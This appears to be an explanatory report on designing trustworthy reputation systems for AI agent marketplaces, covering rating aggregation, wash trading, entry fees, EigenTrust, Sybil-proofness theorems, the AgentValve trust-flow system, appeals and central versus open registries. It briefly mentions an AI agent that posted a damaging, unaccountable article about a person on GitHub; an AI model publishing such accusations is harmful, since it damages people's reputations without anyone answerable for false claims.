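The hardest case is when there is no central score, and thousands of agents swap remarks about a person and each form their own view. The person may be just as badly off, but it is much less clear who did the scoring. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though none of that money goes to the person with the bad score.

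### Warnings worth having

A law that banned all damaging reports about people would protect cheats and abusers. If an agent that books repairs learned that a builder had taken three deposits and vanished, but didn't warn others, the next customer would lose money too. The GDPR allows for such warnings by treating fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to use personal data.

Shambaugh's own posts damaged reputations too. He signed them, linked to the evidence and said what he didn't know. The operator then came forward, and the agent stopped posting on GitHub. Shambaugh also defends the public criticism of Ars Technica, whose reporter apologised, as pressure that keeps people honest. Readers could check those accusations and knew whom to blame if they were false, which wasn't true of the agent's article.

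Even a careful warning system will flag some innocent people, because most people are honest. Suppose 10 of a city's 1,000 builders are cheats, and a system catches 90% of the cheats but also flags 1% of the honest builders. It will flag nine cheats and about ten honest builders. A customer who responds to a warning by asking for references loses very little, but if every agent in the city refuses to hire anyone on the list, about ten honest builders lose their living.

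If the system waited for a second, independent warning before flagging a builder, it would still catch about eight of the ten cheats, and the chance of flagging even one honest builder would fall to about one in ten.

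## Which designs keep shared reputations trustworthy?

Waiting for a second warning protects honest builders only if the warnings come from different people, so it achieves little on a registry where one operator can pose as both witnesses. Designers therefore have to decide how to combine reports, what evidence to require, and whose reports to count.

### Combining the ratings

Suppose seven clients rate a translator 84, 88, 90, 92, 94, 96 and 100, and a rival then adds hostile ratings. The table compares three ways of combining all the ratings. The trimmed mean here drops the single highest and single lowest ratings before averaging.

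| Hostile ratings | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| One 0 | 80.5 | 90.7 | 91 |
| One −10,000 | −1,169.5 | 90.7 | 91 |
| Two 0s | 71.6 | 77.7 | 90 |
| Eight 0s | 42.9 | 41.8 | 0 |

The median and trimmed mean both withstand one hostile rating, however extreme. The median fails only when about half the ratings are hostile, but then it fails completely. Posting eight ratings of zero on Base costs about 2 cents, so the median protects against an attacker with one account but not against an operator with many.

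The median can also hide cheating. A translator that satisfies six of its ten clients and cheats the other four could have six ratings of 100 and four of 0. Its mean rating would be 60, but its median would be 100, so the victims' reports wouldn't lower its score. A registry that uses the median should also show the share of bad reports.

Xiong and colleagues recommend combining scores with a median or trimmed mean and limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. On Base, they found one reviewer had posted 1,181 records about a single agent. They would also give more weight to scores backed by many distinct reviewers with evidence.

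None of this helps if the ratings measure different things. Xiong and colleagues therefore propose a list that specifies each label's unit, its permitted range and whether higher values are better, with one standard label for overall quality. The registry would reject values outside the range. Nuwa, a modified version of the ERC-8004 software, already limits ratings to 0–100, but only its own users benefit.

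### Proof that a deal took place

A registry can require each review to point to a payment or a completed task. For a payment, it would check that the reviewer's account paid the agent's account and that no earlier review cited the same payment. Xiong and colleagues recommend making such evidence compulsory. If that is impractical at first, they suggest counting reviews with and without evidence separately.

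Accepting reviews only from paying customers works better against smears than against self-promotion. A rival would have to pay a translator that charges $20 per job $3,420 to post 171 bad reviews of it. But an operator that wants to praise its own agent can wash trade, which means paying the agent $20 from a second account, sending the money back and repeating. The payments are real and the operator loses only the transaction fees, so a hundred "verified" reviews may cost it very little.

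A commission makes wash trading more expensive. If the marketplace keeps 5% of each payment, every fake review of a $20 job costs the operator $1, about 370 times the median fee for posting a review on Base. Weighting reviews by the amount paid, which Xiong and colleagues also suggest, helps only if there is a cost like this, because otherwise the operator can send larger sums around the same circle.

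Another proposal is for reviewers to put down a stake, which they would lose if a dispute showed that their report was false. Someone has to judge these disputes, and a client with an honest complaint may keep quiet to avoid risking its stake.

Proof of payment also reduces privacy. On a public blockchain, anyone who reads the review can see what the client paid and to whom. A company might not want its competitors to know which agents it hires.

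### What should a new name cost?

An entry fee high enough to stop cheats from starting again under a new name can be a heavy burden for honest newcomers. The translator in the earlier example gained $190 by keeping a week's payments instead of doing the work. If fake ratings let it rebuild its business at once, the fee would have to be at least $190 to deter it. An honest newcomer making a profit of $10 a week would need 19 weeks to earn that back.

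A refundable deposit is much cheaper for honest agents. If the newcomer could have earned 5% a year on its $190, the deposit costs it $9.50 a year, about one week's profit. The newcomer still needs the $190 up front, and clients may make false complaints to claim part of it.

Some websites require effort from new users instead of a fee, by asking them to solve a puzzle that is difficult for computers. A marketplace for AI agents can't use such a puzzle, because it would either exclude legitimate agents or, if AI can solve it, fail to stop fake ones.

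The registry could also link every agent to a person or company that has proved its identity. A ban would then apply to the owner, and the registry could count all of an owner's accounts as one reviewer. But this reveals who runs which agent, and it excludes honest operators who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Friedman and Resnick proposed a compromise in which a trusted intermediary gives each person one pseudonym that can't be replaced, without being able to tell which pseudonym belongs to whom.

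Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping reviewers by verified identity or by who first funded their accounts, and limiting the influence of each group. The funding test needs no documents, but it can wrongly group customers of the same exchange. They also recommend a standard test of whether a registered agent is running, so that a marketplace can hide placeholders and give them no reputation.

### Trusting the friends of friends

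Instead of making identities expensive, a system can give little weight to those that nobody trusts. EigenTrust, an algorithm from the early 2000s, does this for file-sharing networks, where some users upload fake or damaged files. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, calculate trust as follows:

1. Each user subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other user. Negative totals count as zero.
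2. The user divides these totals by their sum, so that the trust it gives out always adds up to 1. If A's totals are 6 for B and 2 for C, A gives B 0.75 and C 0.25. Nobody can gain influence by posting enormous scores.
3. A then weights the opinions of B and C by its trust in them. If B gives D half its trust and C gives D all of its trust, A's trust in D is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625.
4. A repeats this with friends of friends, and so on, until the scores stop changing. Everyone arrives at the same scores, whoever they started with.
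5. In every round, a fixed share *a* of all trust goes to a few users whom the designers trust from the start.

In symbols, each round computes

t_new = (1 − a)·Cᵀ·t_old + a·p,

where t is the list of scores, C is the table of trust shares from step 2 and p divides the reserved share among the pre-trusted users. Without that share, colluders who trust only one another would keep all the trust that reached them.

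Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations with about 60 honest users. When colluders made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake if users chose sources at random, compared with about 10% under EigenTrust. Most of the remaining fakes came from honest users who had shared bad files by mistake.

The colluders did better when some of them acted as spies, who shared good files and gave all the trust they earned to the others. The group could then spread 5,000 fake files while sharing about 400 good ones. When each colluder mixed good and fake files itself, the group had to share more than 1,000 good files to spread the same number of fakes. Kamvar and colleagues also concede that EigenTrust doesn't stop a user who sends a virus once in every hundred downloads. An agent that does many small jobs well and then steals the payment for a large one would pose the same problem.

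Newcomers start with no trust, so EigenTrust reserves a 10% chance of choosing a source with a score of zero. This gives honest newcomers a chance to earn trust, but an attacker can create thousands of fake identities with zero scores, so that honest newcomers are hardly ever chosen. EigenTrust therefore still needs some barrier to entry.

### Why some identities have to count for more

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function can fully resist fake identities. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that swapping the agents' names would swap their scores.

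An attacker can get a top score from any symmetric function by copying the entire network. It creates a fake twin of every agent and has the twins rate one another as the originals do. A symmetric function gives each twin the same score as its original, so the twin of the best-rated agent ties for first place. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function can keep agents from improving their rank even if each may add only one fake identity.

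A resistant system must therefore start from particular participants. EigenTrust starts from its pre-trusted users. Each client could instead start from the agents it already trusts, so the same translator can have different scores for different clients.

Maximum flow is one way to calculate such a personal score. Each agent sets a limit on how much it trusts each of its contacts, and these limits act like the widths of pipes. An agent's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the client through all the pipes at once. No fake identity can score higher than the attacker could have scored alone, because any trust that reaches it must pass through the same pipes.

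In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out that maximum flow limits the score of each fake identity but not their combined total. If three units of trust can reach the attacker, each of 3,000 fakes can have a score of three. Clients that consider each fake separately might then entrust the group with 9,000 units in total.

### AgentValve

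The system described in *AgentValve* closes this gap by using up trust as clients spend money. A client can pay a seller only if a chain of trust connects them, directly or through other agents, with enough unused trust on every link. The payment then reserves that trust until the client reports on the work:

- **Praise** frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link from the client to the seller, worth as much as the payment.
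- **A complaint** permanently destroys the reserved trust.
- **A neutral report**, or none before the deadline, frees the reserved trust and adds nothing.

Suppose Alice's agent trusts one of an attacker's agents with $1, Bob's trusts another with $2, and no other honest agent trusts any of them. Every payment from an honest client to any of the attacker's agents must pass through one of those two links, so the system refuses further payments once $3 is awaiting reports. The attacker can't raise that limit by creating more agents or by wash trading, in which its agents pay and praise one another.

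A new seller has no trust links, so it can buy its first one from an agent that the designers assume is honest. It pays a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust. An attacker that wants clients to risk another $3 on it must pay $3, so it gains nothing by creating more identities.

But the $3 limit only restricts how much the attacker can steal at one time. If the attacker does a $1 job well and the client praises it, the limit rises to $4. If clients don't notice a fraud before the deadline, their trust becomes available again and the attacker can steal $3 repeatedly.

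Malicious buyers can also file complaints that destroy trust between honest agents along the chain. The system limits this damage by capping the length of each chain. If no chain has more than six links, an attacker can destroy at most $5 of honest trust for every $1 it pays honest sellers, though it may recover some of that money through refunds. A buyer can also tie up trust until the deadline by never reporting, then reserve it again.

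*AgentValve* reports tests on artificial networks and on a network of 1,055 participants built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. With up to 10,000 fake identities added, the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Under two simpler policies that added up praise from the whole market, it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The first result confirms that the software behaves as the proof requires. The comparison is less informative because the researchers had set the simpler policies so that each fake added the same amount of risk.

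The results on honest payments matter more for a real marketplace. In the Ethereum network, the system allowed only 50 of 100 payments between random pairs, even with the most generous limits on the number and length of chains. For 44 of the other 50, no set of chains could have carried the full amount. The system allowed every payment in an artificial network of 8,192 agents with many more links.

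AgentValve protects clients in a young market partly by stopping them from dealing with strangers. Even a payment over a single direct link costs about 4 to 21 cents to process on Ethereum, which is too much for jobs worth a few cents.

### Forgetting mistakes without forgetting fraud

Honest reviewers make mistakes and honest agents sometimes do bad work, so agents need a way to recover from bad reports. One option is to let old reports expire. In the early 2000s, eBay's main score counted only the last six months of ratings. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) includes a gradual version, in which reputation fades over time, among its defences against fake identities.

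The right expiry time is hard to find because it applies to mistaken reports of fraud as well as correct ones. To deter the translator from keeping a week's payments, exclusion has to last at least 19 weeks. Suppose an honest translator does ten jobs a week and each client has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a fraud. If one report is enough for a 19-week exclusion, the translator works about ten weeks on average before being excluded, so it spends almost two-thirds of its time shut out.

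The marketplace could instead require two fraud reports in the same week before excluding a translator. An honest translator would then work for about 234 weeks between exclusions, while one that robbed all ten clients would still be caught if at least two of them reported it. But because the rule ignores a single report, a translator could safely rob one client every week, which would raise its weekly profit from $10 to $29.

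Appeals can separate honest agents from guilty ones if an examiner reviews the evidence. Suppose the examiner decides nine cases in ten correctly, and winning saves a translator 19 weeks of exclusion, worth $190. If an appeal costs $25, refunded to winners, an honest translator gains about $168 on average by appealing, while a guilty one loses $3.50, so only honest translators would appeal. This requires that the examiner can see the work and the agreement, and that neither party can bribe them.

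ERC-8004 offers less than this. Clients can revoke their own feedback, which removes it from the average but leaves it visible in the record. Anyone can attach a reply to a report, so a wrongly accused agent can publish its side. But the reply doesn't change the score, so a client that reads only the score will miss it.

An agent that loses an appeal, or can't make one, can earn its reputation back only if someone gives it work. EigenTrust's 10% chance of choosing a user with no trust also helps with this. A marketplace could offer excluded agents small jobs and pay them after delivery, so that they have little to steal.

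### One operator or an open registry?

A central operator can provide most of these safeguards more easily. A company that runs a marketplace sees every payment, can charge a commission and can check who owns each agent without publishing the owner's name. It can also hear appeals and delete false reports. And it can change the rules for everyone at once, as eBay did when it stopped sellers from retaliating against buyers.

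A central operator can also use trust networks. Post, Shah and Mislove designed Bazaar, the forerunner of AgentValve, for ordinary online marketplaces. It calculates reputations from the maximum flow through a network of past successful deals.

But outsiders have to trust the operator's claims about how well its scores work. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) observes that many systems rely on secret algorithms, extra information about users or avoiding high-stakes uses. He compares this with cryptography before it had a formal theory, and proposes a system with a proven guarantee instead. An operator could also favour sellers that pay it more, or remove an agent without explanation.

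The operator's control of the data also discourages users from leaving. *Webs of Trust* objects that companies such as Airbnb and Uber own the records of their users' dealings, so a user with a long, spotless history on one platform has to start from nothing on another. This makes it hard for new platforms to attract users.

An open registry should let an agent take its record anywhere, and nobody could delete the record or charge for access to it. Clients could choose among competing scoring services instead of relying on one company's scores. Researchers can also check the data themselves. Xiong and colleagues could measure suspicious feedback on ERC-8004 only because every record was public.

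So far, ERC-8004 hasn't delivered portable reputations. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores of the same agents on different blockchains. They sent their findings to the team behind the standard and used its comments in their paper, but they didn't build or test their proposed changes. The number of registered identities kept growing, and had passed 550,000 by October 2026 according to *AgentValve*.

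Open systems also need some authority. Somebody has to choose EigenTrust's pre-trusted users and the agents that sell AgentValve's first trust links, because treating every identity alike won't work, as Cheng and Friedman's theorem shows. If each client starts from its own contacts instead, nobody has to make that choice for the whole market, but a new client with no contacts can't judge anyone.

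For now, a central operator is the safer choice for expensive jobs, where clients most need verified owners and someone to settle disputes. For cheap jobs, an open registry can be good enough if clients don't rely on its average rating. Helixa, a scoring service for agents on Base, ignores that average and calculates its own score from 0 to 100. Its customers still have to decide whether to trust Helixa, but they can switch to another service without the agents losing their records.
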